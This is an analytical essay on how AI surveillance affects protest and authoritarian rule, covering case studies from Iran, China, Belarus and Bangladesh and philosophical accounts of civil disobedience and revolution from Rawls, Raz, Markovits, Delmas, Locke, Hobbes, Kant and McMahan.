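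Bencherif argues that governments with such systems rarely need to punish anyone. If the authorities identify the organisers on Saturday, and the organisers know it, Sunday's march may never take place. The locations of the cameras show whom a government wants to watch, but not how many people stayed at home as a result. Surveillance does not always deter protest, however. Kenyan police had had a camera network in Nairobi for about a decade when crowds stormed parliament over a tax bill in June 2024, and President William Ruto dropped the bill the next day. But surveillance can still help the police find protesters later, and human-rights monitors recorded dozens of abductions of government critics in the months that followed.

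### Why a watched country can still surprise its ruler

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that prediction will always be a weak point for autocrats. A system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. If the government sets it low, the system flags many innocent people, who may become angry, but if it sets it high, the system misses real opponents. Better software can shift the trade-off between these two errors but can't eliminate it.

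Real opponents are rare, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a system scans a million people, ten of them planning a revolt, and correctly classifies 99% of the plotters and 99% of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten plotters, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a plotter.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of computing power can overcome this arithmetic, because further evidence can. A second, equally accurate check whose errors were independent of the first's would reduce the 10,000 false alarms to about 100. Human analysts might take months to check so many people, but a ruler with a vast AI workforce could do it quickly. In practice, though, the second check would often use the same unreliable data and repeat the first one's mistakes. A ruler might also decide to detain all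 10,000. The risk to him would depend on how much trouble their families and neighbours could cause.

Poor data is a harder problem to solve. Beijing judges local officials partly on how calm their districts are, so they have a reason to hide bad news. If Beijing demands vigilance instead, they may exaggerate threats to look loyal, and companies selling surveillance systems may overstate how well they work. Citizens also use coded language or move their conversations to private chats. A ruler could have a precise-looking risk score for every citizen but little idea of what they think. Replacing local officials with AI would remove some of these incentives to lie, but frightened citizens would still hide their opinions.

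The main example is China's "zero-covid" policy, under which a health app gave each person a green, yellow or red code. The code could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public building or even leave home. Some people received red codes by mistake and had no workable way to appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That October a man hung banners from a Beijing bridge denouncing the "dictator", and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban.

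On 7 December the government announced its largest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began. It also detained some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening, sudden retreat and renewed repression "threshold whiplash".

The protests were only one reason for the retreat, since the lockdowns had also become very expensive. The Communist Party stayed in power. The health codes are also an imperfect test of predictive policing, because they applied a health rule to everyone and did not try to identify future dissidents. Still, the episode shows that digital control of daily life can create a grievance shared by so many people that tracking individuals no longer contains it.

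This is compatible with the findings on facial recognition, which cover an earlier period and mostly small events. The police may prevent many local protests over wages or land, and so deprive their superiors of the warnings those protests would have given. Unrest would then be rarer but more dangerous to the government. Nobody has yet tested this, and a government with a reliable army could survive the larger protests too.

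### Technology or loyal soldiers?

Comparing uprisings where governments used similar tools but the results differed helps show how much technology decides the outcome. The philosopher John Locke argued in 1690 that people may rebel when rulers attack the lives and liberties they should protect. In *The Right of Rebellion in the Digital Communication Age*, Gabriele Giacomini (2025) asks whether people can still rebel successfully, and examines uprisings in Iran, Egypt, Hong Kong and Belarus. The table adds two later uprisings.

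| Uprising | Technology on the government's side | Army and police | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2009 | Slower internet, blocked websites, online tracking of activists | Stayed loyal, along with the Basij militia | The government survived. |
| Egypt, 2011 | A shutdown of the internet and mobile phones | The army let Mubarak fall | Mubarak resigned, but the army took power in 2013. |
| Hong Kong, 2019–20 | Online disinformation by pro-government accounts | The police stayed loyal | Hong Kong withdrew an extradition bill, but Beijing imposed a national-security law. |
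| Belarus, 2020 | An internet shutdown and control of the national telecoms company | Stayed loyal | President Alexander Lukashenko survived. |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | Internet shutdowns | The police fired on crowds, but the army refused to enforce a final curfew | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled. |
| Iran, 2026 | AI-driven street cameras | Security forces and foreign militias fired on crowds | The government survived the uprising. |

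The governments of Egypt, Belarus and Bangladesh all cut off the internet. Belarusians coped best, because the country had a large software industry and many protesters knew how to stay in touch during the shutdown. Yet Lukashenko stayed in power while the other two leaders fell. The army made the difference in these cases. Belarusian workers went on strike at several large state factories, but the strikes faded as the authorities arrested and dismissed the organisers.

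Iran's protests in January 2026 were the largest since the 1979 revolution, with millions of people on the streets across all 31 provinces, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian. The government had installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the dress code, but the cameras had not stopped women from defying it, and they didn't keep the crowds at home. The regime still survived, because its troops were willing to fire on the protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though estimates vary widely.

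Organisation also matters, especially after the ruler has gone. Giacomini cites the question of why Iranians succeeded in 1979 without the internet and failed in 2009 with it. The earlier movement had stronger leadership, deeper organisation and wider support. Oil workers also went on strike, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. In Egypt, social media helped bring together many groups that rejected any hierarchy. They helped remove Mubarak but had no structure capable of replacing him, and a former defence minister eventually took his place.

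Giacomini concludes that digital tools help protesters most at the beginning, and that a regime needs time to turn the same tools against them. If the population doesn't join in large numbers or the ruling group doesn't split quickly, the government recovers. He chose uprisings that failed or were later reversed, so his cases can't show how often technology determines the outcome. But they show that an internet shutdown is not enough to save a ruler whose army has abandoned him.

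The comparison may still understate the effect of technology, because surveillance could partly explain the loyalty that decided these uprisings. Soldiers are more likely to change sides when they think the movement is winning, and surveillance can keep it looking small. A ruler can also use AI to watch the soldiers. If software read every officer's messages, the few who were thinking of refusing orders might never discover that others agreed with them.

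### What would strikes and defections still achieve?

A movement's chances against an AI dictatorship would depend on which people the ruler had replaced with AI. He might automate the police long before the economy, or the other way round.

| | The ruler still needs most workers | The ruler no longer needs most workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human enforcers | Strikes and defections can both succeed, as in Iran in 1978–79. | Strikes lose their force, but soldiers can still refuse. |
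| Automated enforcers | No soldier can defect, but strikes are still costly. | Neither is likely to succeed unless the machines fail or the ruler's allies turn on him. |

If machines replaced enforcers but not other workers, strikes would still work against some government demands. Norway's teachers used a similar tactic in 1942, when the pro-Nazi government of Vidkun Quisling ordered them into a new union that would serve its ideology. Most refused. The police arrested about 1,000 of them and sent roughly half to forced labour in the Arctic, but the rest would not give in. Quisling dropped the plan, and the prisoners were home within the year. The teachers won without persuading the German occupiers to change sides, because the government couldn't make them teach what it wanted by sending them to camps. However, they did not remove the government, which lasted until Germany's defeat in 1945.

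If machines did the work but humans still enforced the regime's orders, Bangladesh would be the more useful example. Students began that uprising over a quota for government jobs, and few of them did work the state depended on. They won because the protests spread and the army refused to keep killing. Unemployed citizens could hope for a similar outcome, as long as soldiers still had families among them.

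The few workers a ruler still needed after partial automation could have a lot of power. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to make the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. Chenoweth reports that the government closed all but three crossings. Nurses and doctors were a small part of the workforce, but nobody could replace them during an epidemic.

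If machines replaced both enforcers and workers, mass protest might still shame the ruler, or show foreign governments and his own allies how unpopular he was. Protesters could not count on violence against them backfiring, because public anger hurts a ruler mainly by causing strikes, defections and revolts. Boycotts would also be weak if most citizens had no wages and lived on state payments.

Every campaign behind the 51% success rate faced human enforcers who could change sides, so the figure should not be applied to a fully automated state. Unarmed movements have done poorly since 2010, but that is no reason to prefer weapons, because violent campaigns have done far worse over the same years and an armed group would have to fight the machines that had made defection impossible.

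### Could movements use AI too?

Chenoweth, who admits to knowing little about AI, argues that democracy movements must not leave it to governments and technology companies. In the lecture, Chenoweth suggests that AI could map which businesses and officials support a ruler, help a movement test its plans, translate between activists in different countries and draft legal complaints. It could also save volunteers time on routine messages.

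Movements have already used AI to expose fraud and inform voters. During Russia's 2018 elections, a group trained an algorithm on webcam footage from polling stations to recognise normal voting movements. It searched far more video than people could have watched and found hundreds of cases of someone stuffing a ballot box with a stack of marked ballots. An activist in Venezuela used a chatbot to give people accurate voting information before an election, according to the Ash Center. Both projects gave citizens better information, but neither could make a government give up power, and Russia's rulers stayed in office.

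Access to AI is also unequal. Governments have more computing power, data and money than activists, and Bencherif warns that an app for monitoring corruption is no match for a police control room. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a dilemma for activists choosing a model. American companies offer some of the most capable models, but a company can raise its price or withdraw access, and activists have to send sensitive information to its servers. Activists can run open models themselves, but companies in authoritarian countries built many of these, and outsiders may struggle to find hidden restrictions in them.

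Chenoweth also worries that an AI adviser on strategy would learn mostly from the movements of the past 125 years, even though the methods that worked for them have been working less often. Its advice would be least reliable in an automated state, because no past movement has faced one.

AI could also worsen a weakness in protest movements that Chenoweth identified in 2020. Social media made it easy to gather a crowd without first building an organisation, and AI that writes the posts and plans the march would make it even easier. Movements need members who trust one another enough to stay on strike when the arrests begin, and software can't create that trust. AI can take over paperwork and give organisers more time to build trust, but this helps only while the ruler still needs the people they are organising.

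## When may citizens break the law while democracy still partly works?

Many of the strikes and marches that bring down dictators are illegal, and few people object once the ruler has abolished elections. Breaking the law is harder to justify in a country where people can still vote, sue and campaign, even if some of these channels have begun to fail. Citizens there have reasons to obey laws they oppose, and anyone who breaks one has to show that something outweighs those reasons.

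### Why obey a law you voted against?

Suppose parliament votes, after an open debate, to let the police use face recognition in railway stations. A citizen who opposed the law had the same vote as everyone else and can campaign to repeal it. If she blocks a station until the police remove the cameras, she gives her own opinion more weight than her neighbours' votes. She also treats them unfairly, because she expects them to obey the laws her side passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* notes that critics have called such protest political "blackmail" and a sign of arrogance. *Democratic Disobedience* (Markovits, 2005) defends some illegal protest but agrees that in a democracy it carries "a taint of autocracy", since even unselfish people can impose their will on others.

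Letting everyone judge for themselves when to break the law is also dangerous. People have broken it for causes as different as stopping wars, stopping abortions and defying public-health rules during the pandemic, and most felt sure they were right. Someone who appeals to her conscience to defend a blockade against cameras must either allow all these people the same defence or explain why her case is different.

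On the traditional view, a legitimate government has a right to rule, and its citizens therefore have an obligation to obey. Dagger calls this the standard view in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*. Many philosophers now doubt that people must obey every law simply because it is the law. For example, it is hard to say whom a driver wrongs by running a red light at an empty desert junction. But this doubt does little to weaken the argument from equal say, which concerns laws that people made together in a fair contest. A stronger objection is that the contest was unfair. The citizen at the railway station would owe her neighbours much less restraint if the government had hidden the cameras from parliament or used them to frighten one party's voters.

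### Rawls's conditions

*John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, reprinted from the American philosopher's book *A Theory of Justice*, gives the most influential account of when people may nevertheless break the law. Rawls defines civil disobedience as public, nonviolent and conscientious lawbreaking, which is now the standard definition. The protesters appeal to principles of justice that most citizens already share. They may break a trespass or traffic law instead of the law they object to, since nobody should commit treason to protest against a harsh treason law. They act openly and accept the legal penalty. Rawls compares this to giving a bond, because people who are willing to accept punishment for their convictions are more likely to be sincere.

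His first condition is that the injustice must be substantial and clear. He mainly means the denial of basic liberties, such as the right to vote or to practise a religion, and blatant denials of equal opportunity. He would normally leave taxes to the political process because reasonable people disagree about which taxes are unjust. This condition can be hard for opponents of AI surveillance to meet. A ban on voting is visible to everyone, but software that secretly ranks citizens by political risk could restrict their liberty without anyone noticing. Protesters would have to prove that the software existed before they could call the injustice clear.

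Protesters must also have tried legal appeals in good faith. They need not have tried every appeal, since they could go on petitioning forever, and it is enough that the majority has proved immovable or apathetic. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise two objections. There may always be another legal avenue, such as appealing to a new administration, and people who obeyed a fugitive slave law while campaigning against it would have had to take part in the injustice. Rawls answers the first by saying that some injustices are so extreme that nobody has a duty to try legal means first. He answers the second by treating a personal refusal to do wrong separately from civil disobedience, and says that a soldier need not follow an evil order while waiting for a higher authority to review it.

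Rawls's last condition is that groups with equally good claims coordinate their protests and hold back where necessary, because if many broke the law at once, they might compete for the public's attention and weaken respect for the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that there may be no time for this, and that one group's justification for breaking the law should not depend on whether another agrees to cooperate. Leaders of different movements can also hardly negotiate if the police read their messages.

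These conditions apply only to what Rawls calls a nearly just society, a democracy that is mostly well ordered but still commits some serious injustices. Citizens face a real conflict between a duty to obey the majority and a duty to oppose injustice only in such a society. There is also little point in appealing to the majority's sense of justice unless the majority has one and can act on it. Rawls thinks nonviolent opposition to a thoroughly corrupt government raises no special difficulty, because if any means of changing the system are justified, peaceful ones are.

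His conditions were therefore never meant for people living under an AI dictatorship. They also fit some of the best-known civil disobedience badly. The southern American states that Martin Luther King confronted kept most Black citizens from voting, so it is hard to call them nearly just. Jubb (2019), in *Disaggregating Political Authority*, thinks the theory is, if anything, too permissive. According to the encyclopedia's summary, he objects that it treats a whole political order as either legitimate or not, although a government can have an honest electoral mandate and still fail to protect some people's liberties. Jubb's distinction is useful when a democracy only partly works, because a protester could accept that parliament may set her taxes while denying that the interior ministry may run a surveillance system no law authorises.

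### Raz, Markovits and Delmas

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1979 that people have no right to civil disobedience in a liberal state, because the law there already gives everyone adequate ways to take part in politics. A right protects people even when they use it badly, so a right to civil disobedience would cover protesters with bad causes as well as good ones. Raz thinks a particular illegal protest may still be justified, but only on its merits. In an illiberal state, which denies people some of these ways to take part in politics, they may use them as though the law allowed it, for example by holding opposition meetings that the government has banned.

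The main objection to Raz's argument is that real states are liberal in some respects and illiberal in others. A country may have honest elections and a free press while its police photograph everyone who attends a rally. A defender of Raz can answer by asking, for each political right, whether the law protects it. This helps, but AI surveillance can frighten people out of using a right they still have in law. Raz's reasoning should still apply if people are too afraid to attend a lawful meeting, though citizens and courts may disagree about how much fear is enough.

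Markovits, a law professor at Yale, is more interested in failures of the democratic process, which he calls democratic deficits. A deficit arises when a policy that voters never really considered or no longer support stays in force, and the usual institutions keep it off the agenda. He compares this to a person who has decided to eat out and stops thinking about the cost. People need settled plans to get anything done, but they sometimes benefit from being made to reconsider them, and illegal protest can make a democracy reconsider its policies. The typical signs of a deficit are that no major party supports the alternative, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference.

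Markovits's example is the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. In the early 1960s its leaders rejected civil disobedience as undemocratic because most people disagreed with them. Markovits thinks they were wrong, since the public had never properly debated nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the campaign did break the law to oppose new NATO missiles. The Labour Party fought the 1983 election on unilateral disarmament and lost badly, and the campaign failed to keep the missiles out. Markovits still counts this as a democratic success because the government had to defend its policy in public. He sees a similar aim in the illegal protests of some American opponents of abortion, who wanted to return the issue to democratic debate after the Supreme Court largely removed it from politics in 1973.

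On this account, losing a vote is not in itself a democratic deficit. Protesters may force the public to reconsider a policy but not to change it, and their justification ends once the public has reconsidered, even if it reaffirms the policy. Critics can object that every losing side believes a better debate would have gone its way, and that a blockade meant to make a government reconsider also pressures it to give in. Markovits admits that deficits are hard to diagnose, but says serious rights violations are too. He adds that his argument is of little use to people who want to impose their own policy, because it forbids them to do so. His reply is most convincing when protesters say in advance what would count as reconsideration, such as a free vote in parliament.

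Candice Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* (2018) challenges the idea that disobedience must be civil. Crooked Timber's review, *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018), contrasts the book with the "standard view", in which protesters act openly and nonviolently and accept their punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Delmas argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, including fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also require people to resist injustice. If citizens must rescue people when they can do so without unreasonable risk or sacrifice, they still have that duty when the law forbids sheltering refugees. Resistance sometimes has to be covert, as when the Underground Railroad kept its routes secret to protect the people it was helping.

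This could license people who are sincere but mistaken, and secrecy makes their mistakes harder to correct. The Weather Underground, a radical left-wing group, bombed American government buildings in the 1970s. Markovits quotes a former member who came to see that people who feel they have right on their side can do horrific things. In 2021 Tina Peters, a Republican election official in Colorado, helped an outsider copy data from voting machines because she believed the 2020 presidential election had been rigged. She found no proof, and a jury convicted her in 2024.

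A defender of Delmas can reply that the duty depends on a real injustice, and that feeling certain is not enough. Obedience has also led to terrible mistakes, as when officials returned escaped slaves to their owners. But neither point helps a person who must decide today whether her evidence is good enough. Someone who acts covertly or destroys things should need stronger evidence than someone who sits down in a road, because nobody else can check her reasoning before she acts.

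### Blocking, leaking and disabling

Suppose a democracy still holds elections, but its police can identify almost anyone from camera footage and phone data. Its citizens consider three illegal acts, each further from Rawls's model than the last.

In the first case, a court has ruled that a police centre which tracks people across the capital has no basis in law. Ministers ignore the ruling, nobody will enforce it, and the centre stays open, so 200 residents sit down at its entrance. The argument from equal say has much less force here, because the residents are breaking a trespass law to make the government obey a judgment, not to overturn a fair vote. Their case would be much weaker if a higher court were due to hear an appeal the following week.

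The blockade could still harm innocent people. Staff could not get to work, and the centre may also help to find missing children. A protest that lasts a day and lets emergency workers through is therefore easier to defend than one that closes the centre for months. It is also closer to what Markovits has in mind, because it draws attention to the policy without trying to end it by force.

The residents are acting openly, which Rawls values as evidence of sincerity, but openness is weaker evidence than it once was. Where the police identify everyone, a protester could not have hidden, so she gives up nothing by showing her face. She can still explain her reasons, wait for the police and appear in court, and it is fair to ask her to accept a fine there. But Rawls's requirement that protesters accept the legal consequences of their actions does not cover a secret risk score that later loses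 them a job, because no court has imposed that punishment.

In the second case, an analyst at the interior ministry discovers that an AI system has selected 4,000 critics of the government for extra tax audits and border checks. The minister has told parliament that no such list exists, and she gives a journalist proof that it does. Because the list is secret, voters, legislators and judges can do nothing about it. If there is an independent inspector or a parliamentary committee with access to secrets, she should normally go there before going to the press. She has no such duty if the inspector answers to the minister and would probably warn him.

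A careless leak could publish the names of the people it was meant to protect, which might expose them to attack. It could also reveal legitimate investigations. The analyst is therefore easier to defend if she discloses only what proves the abuse. In 2016, a committee of the US House of Representatives complained that most of the documents Edward Snowden took had nothing to do with individual privacy.

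It is unreasonable to ask the analyst to announce her plan, because the ministry would stop her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics of Rawls make the same point about advance warning in general. It adds that some philosophers count Snowden's leaks as civil disobedience because he took responsibility afterwards. Other philosophers call covert acts uncivil without assuming they are wrong.

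The political theorist William Scheuerman argues that people cannot reasonably be expected to accept punishment when they face very long sentences. American courts have not let people charged under the Espionage Act defend a leak by arguing that the public needed to know. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee has proposed legal defences based on sincere conviction and on necessity, which would give leakers more reason to appear in court. If software identified every leaker within hours, requiring them all to accept prison would mainly protect governments with something to hide.

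The third case takes place a month before an election. Police have installed face-recognition cameras outside the opposition's offices, and several public employees have lost their jobs after visiting. The courts will not hear a challenge until after the vote, though the vote itself could remove the government. Activists secretly disable the cameras. This may make it safe for people to campaign, but it may also give the government an excuse to postpone the vote.

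The harm of disabling cameras depends partly on what else the cameras do. They may deter burglars or record police violence. Cameras inside polling stations can expose fraud, as they did in Russia in 2018, so disabling them would help the people committing it. Smashing cameras also damages property, which some philosophers count as violence. Others think property damage needs its own category because it is different from injuring a person.

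Opponents of London's charge on polluting vehicles also thought they were resisting oppressive surveillance when they damaged or stole hundreds of its cameras in 2023. They complained that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, had not proposed extending the charge across the city at the previous election. That complaint resembles a claim of democratic deficit, but it lost its force in May 2024, when Londoners re-elected Khan after a campaign in which the charge was a major issue. In the imagined case, by contrast, the cameras interfere with the election that is supposed to settle the dispute.

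People who disable cameras would be stopped if they acted openly. They could still take responsibility after the election if independent judges would try them, and refusing to do even that would count against them. But nobody could fairly demand that of them if the governing party controlled the courts.

The table applies the four accounts to these cases, which none of the four philosophers discussed.

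| | Blocking the centre | Leaking the list | Disabling the cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Allowed if the residents remain peaceful and the injustice is clear | Outside his definition because it is covert, so his conditions do not settle it | Outside his definition, and closer to militant resistance |
| Raz | No general right, but the protest may be justified on its merits | Stronger, because the list punishes people for political activity | A right to attend meetings, but not clearly a right to damage property |
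| Markovits | Allowed in order to force a public debate, but not to close the centre for good | Strong, because voters cannot debate what they do not know | Weak, because secret coercion rarely opens up debate |
| Delmas | Allowed, and perhaps required | Perhaps required of someone who holds the proof | Allowed only if the danger is serious and gentler means would fail |

The leak has stronger support than disabling the cameras, even though both are covert, because it gives other people the information they need to use lawful channels. The activists who disable cameras settle the matter themselves.

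### What if nobody could break the law?

All three acts are possible only because the state cannot prevent them, and automated enforcement could change that. Software could hold every car to the speed limit, keep a station gate shut to anyone on a list, or block donations to a banned organisation. The red health codes that reportedly kept bank customers in Henan away from a protest were a crude version of this.

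The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls such methods technological management. People can choose to break an ordinary law, which sets out what they ought to do or what will happen if they don't, but technological management removes that choice. Brownsword worries that people would then have fewer opportunities to do the right thing because it is right. Someone who cannot steal deserves no credit for not stealing, and people who never have to make such choices may become worse at making them.

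A society whose laws cannot be broken could also lose a way of discovering that they are unjust. The Lovings' case against Virginia's ban on interracial marriage began when police arrested them for living in the state as a married couple. If a computer had made it impossible for them to live together there, they would have had no conviction to challenge. Rosa Parks's arrest on a segregated bus in 1955 set off a boycott that lasted over a year. If the bus had been designed so that she could not keep her seat, there would have been no arrest to protest.

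Officials would also lose some of their freedom to depart from the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of jurors who refuse to convict someone under an unjust law. Jurors would not have that choice if penalties were automatic, or if a locked gate prevented the offence, because there would be no case for them to decide.

The reply is that perfect enforcement of a just law wrongs no one. Nobody has a right to drive drunk, and crashes involving drunk drivers kill more than 10,000 people a year in the United States. In 2021 Congress told regulators to require new cars to have technology that prevents drunk driving. A driver whose car will not start has lost an opportunity to show self-control, but that is worth far less than another person's life. Perfect enforcement might also be fairer, because police discretion often favours people with money or connections. It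 could also speed up reform. Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get bad laws repealed.

This reply answers Brownsword's worry about moral choice well, at least for serious crimes. He accepts that technology may sometimes protect the basic conditions people need to live and make choices. The reply is weaker against the worry about unjust laws. Grant's argument works when a law burdens people with enough votes to change it, but the Lovings belonged to a small and unpopular minority. The reply also assumes that the law is just, which is often disputed, and a government that can enforce just laws perfectly can usually use the same equipment to enforce unjust ones.

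Mei and Broyde offer a partial remedy. They draw on early modern Protestant ideas about lawful resistance to argue that people have a constitutional right to refuse automated systems that impose a moral orthodoxy or intrude on their conscience. People could go to court over a credible threat to this right, without first breaking the law or suffering harm. This would help people like the Lovings if judges were independent and the system was public. It would also need limits, because some people would claim a right of conscience to avoid taxes or discriminate against customers. Rawls notes that the law cannot always give way to conscience, since it must forbid human sacrifice even to sincere believers.

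Much depends on what else an enforcement device can do. A breath-test lock that works only inside the car can stop a drunk driver, but it can't track where sober drivers go. A network that lets officials disable any car remotely would also prevent drunk driving, but officials could use it to stop opposition supporters from driving to a march.

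## When is it justified to overthrow a government?

Revolutionaries want to replace the government, while people who block a road or leak a document usually want it to change course. Revolutionaries can sometimes succeed without weapons, as the crowds in Manila did in 1986, and an unarmed revolution is easier to defend because it may not kill anyone. Philosophers have argued mostly about armed revolution because it almost always kills people, including some who had no part in the government's crimes.

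### Locke's argument

In the *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke defended revolution in four steps:

1. People have rights to life, liberty and property that do not depend on any government.
2. They set up a government to protect those rights, and it holds its power in trust for that purpose.
3. A government that gravely violates those rights breaks the trust and loses its authority.
4. The power to protect the rights then returns to the people, who may use force to defend them.

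On this view, revolution is collective self-defence against a ruler who has attacked the people he was supposed to protect. Locke expected people to put up with bad laws and poor judgement, and to revolt only after "a long train of abuses". But he thought a ruler could break the people's trust without killing anyone, for example by stopping the legislature from meeting or changing the way elections work without the people's consent. A dictator who used AI to rig every election would also break that trust, even if he never hurt anybody.

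The second step is the easiest to attack, because hardly any government began with an agreement. David Hume objected in 1748 that most began with conquest or usurpation. Locke's defenders can drop the historical claim and still make the moral claim that nobody has a right to rule except for the benefit of the people he rules.

### Hobbes and Kant against revolution

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, near the end of the English civil wars. He thought that without a power strong enough to keep everyone in check, people would live in constant fear of one another, and that almost any government was better than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed a subject to resist only in self-defence, when the government was about to kill her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Revolution* describes how Locke extended the right of resistance to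 threats against liberty and property.

Locke was also more optimistic about what happens when a government falls, because he thought people's habits and customs would still restrain most violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the danger depends on what organisations people already have, so it agrees with neither philosopher. The American colonists had elected assemblies, where they had learned to organise and lead. In the early stages of the Russian Revolution, by contrast, mutinous soldiers and striking workers acted separately, and rival factions fought one another. Iran's revolution began with scattered student protests, which Ayatollah Khomeini turned into a mass movement by using a network of religious institutions. This organisation reduced the risk of anarchy, but it did not produce a free government.

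An AI dictatorship could make Hobbes's warning more serious. Constant surveillance might prevent people from building any organisation able to take over, and the ruler's AI systems might run the electricity supply and the banks. But AI would undermine one of Hobbes's main reasons for trusting an absolute ruler. He argued that a king's interests match his subjects', because no king can be rich or secure if his people are poor or too weak to fight his enemies. A ruler with an automated economy and army could be rich and secure even if his people were poor and weak.

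Immanuel Kant objected to revolution regardless of how dangerous it is. He argued that a person who enforces her own view of her rights imposes her will on others who may disagree, and that only a public authority acting for everyone can settle such disputes justly. Revolutionaries destroy that authority and put their private judgement in its place. Kant concluded that people must endure even "what is held to be an unbearable abuse of supreme authority".

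The obvious objection is that a dictator also imposes a private will on everyone else. Kant called a government that treats its subjects like children the greatest despotism imaginable. His defenders can answer that a bad public authority is still better than none because people can reform it, but this is no longer true if AI has closed every route to reform. Some of Kant's interpreters add that a regime which uses force without law or freedom is not a state, so his prohibition does not protect it.

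Kant also held that if a revolution succeeds, people must obey the new government. He would therefore condemn an AI-enabled coup while it was happening but require everyone to obey its leader once it succeeded. If the leader could never lose power, this rule would protect them permanently, even though it was meant to protect the public authority they had destroyed.

### Four conditions for an armed revolution

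Modern philosophers usually treat armed revolution as a kind of war and judge it by conditions from the ethics of war, including just cause, necessity, proportionality and a reasonable chance of success. Many also require the rebels to have authority to act for the people, which raises the question of who may decide to revolt.

The clearest just cause is ending what Buchanan calls a "resolute severe tyranny", such as Cambodia under Pol Pot, whose government caused the deaths of about a fifth of the population or more between 1975 and 1979. A revolution to preserve slavery, or to replace a decent liberal state with a brutal theocracy, has no just cause. Sometimes the cause is unclear because the rebels want different things. Liberals, communists and clerics all helped to overthrow the shah of Iran but disagreed about what should replace him. Someone may have good reasons to join a revolution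 after it has begun, even if the people who started it did not have good reasons.

Necessity means that no less harmful method would work. Citizens who cannot vote do not need an armed revolution if they can force change through strikes, protests, or civil or uncivil disobedience. Polish workers could not vote the communists out in 1988, but their strikes helped bring the government to the negotiating table, and the talks led to the election that Solidarity won in June 1989. An armed revolt in 1988 would have killed people to win what strikes were about to achieve, although nobody could be sure of that at the time.

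A revolution is proportionate if the good it does is greater than the harm. The philosopher Jeff McMahan divides this condition in two. Narrow proportionality concerns people who are liable to harm, meaning that they have lost some of their protection against it through their own conduct. A pickpocket is liable to some harm, but it would be wrong to kill him to save a wallet. Wide proportionality concerns harm to everyone else, such as families living near the fighting.

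The chance of success matters because a failed revolution gets people killed and leaves the tyranny in place. Even rebels who win may be unable to keep order afterwards. Revolutionary wars are often especially brutal because fighters and civilians are hard to tell apart, and some people use the chaos to settle private quarrels. Cambodians had a just cause against Pol Pot and no peaceful way to remove him, but they had little hope of winning alone. Vietnam's army drove him out in January 1979.

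### A dictatorship that kills almost no one

Now suppose that a ruler takes power with the help of AI and governs for 30 years. Crime is rare, medical care is free, and automated industry provides everyone with a comfortable income. The ruler has never executed anyone. But there are no elections, and his critics find that their posts reach nobody and that every hall they try to book is full. When they plan a march, the police detain the organisers for a few hours that morning. AI systems can keep this system going indefinitely.

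In *Revolution Against Non-violent Oppression*, Kapelner calls such a government "stably non-violent" because it does not kill or torture its citizens and is unlikely to start. He accepted in 2019 that severe oppression was almost never non-violent, but he expected better surveillance to make non-violent methods more attractive to rulers.

| Condition | Pol Pot's Cambodia | The bloodless dictatorship |
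|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Ending mass killing | Restoring political rights |
| Necessity | No peaceful method could remove the regime. | No peaceful method works, if the ruler's control is as complete as it seems. |
| Proportionality | Easy to meet, because the regime was killing so many people | Disputed, because a revolution would kill people and the regime does not |
| Chance of success | Poor without foreign help | Very poor |

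### Are political rights worth killing for?

Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that winning the vote does not justify killing. In their view, people's interests in staying alive and avoiding torture or slavery are more urgent than their interest in voting, so killing to win the vote would do more harm than it prevented. Norman, as quoted by Kapelner, rejects "a general and undifferentiated right to kill in defence of one's liberty".

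Rodin supports this view in *The Myth of National Self-Defence* with the example of a corporate takeover. In 2010 the American firm Kraft bought Cadbury, a British chocolate company that had built up its own traditions and a loyal workforce over almost two centuries. Cadbury's three top executives left within a day, and 400 people lost their jobs when a factory closed. Nobody thought that the staff would have been justified in using guns to defend the company's independence. Rodin infers that the value of a self-governing community cannot by itself explain why a nation may kill for its independence.

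He was writing about foreign invasion, but a bloodless dictatorship raises the same problem. The comparison with Kraft's takeover of Cadbury has limits, because Cadbury's shareholders agreed to sell, its employees could resign, and Kraft gained no power to police their private lives. The dictator's subjects never agreed to his rule, and he could stop them from leaving.

#### Many smaller wrongs

In *War as Self-Defense*, McMahan (2004) replied to Rodin that smaller wrongs can add up. Killing an invader to protect one person's share in self-government might be disproportionate, but killing a limited number to protect that interest for millions might be proportionate.

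McMahan later made this claim more precise. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?*, he imagines someone who will cause a barely noticeable pain to each of a thousand strangers. He thinks it would be wrong to kill this person, however many strangers there were. He compares this with Derek Parfit's example of a thousand torturers who each add a tiny pain to the same thousand victims, so that every victim suffers agony. It would be permissible to kill all the torturers if nothing else could stop them. Small contributions therefore count when together they do serious harm to individuals. In the bloodless dictatorship, the first question is how bad a life without political power is for each person, because a large population cannot make up for a harm that is too slight.

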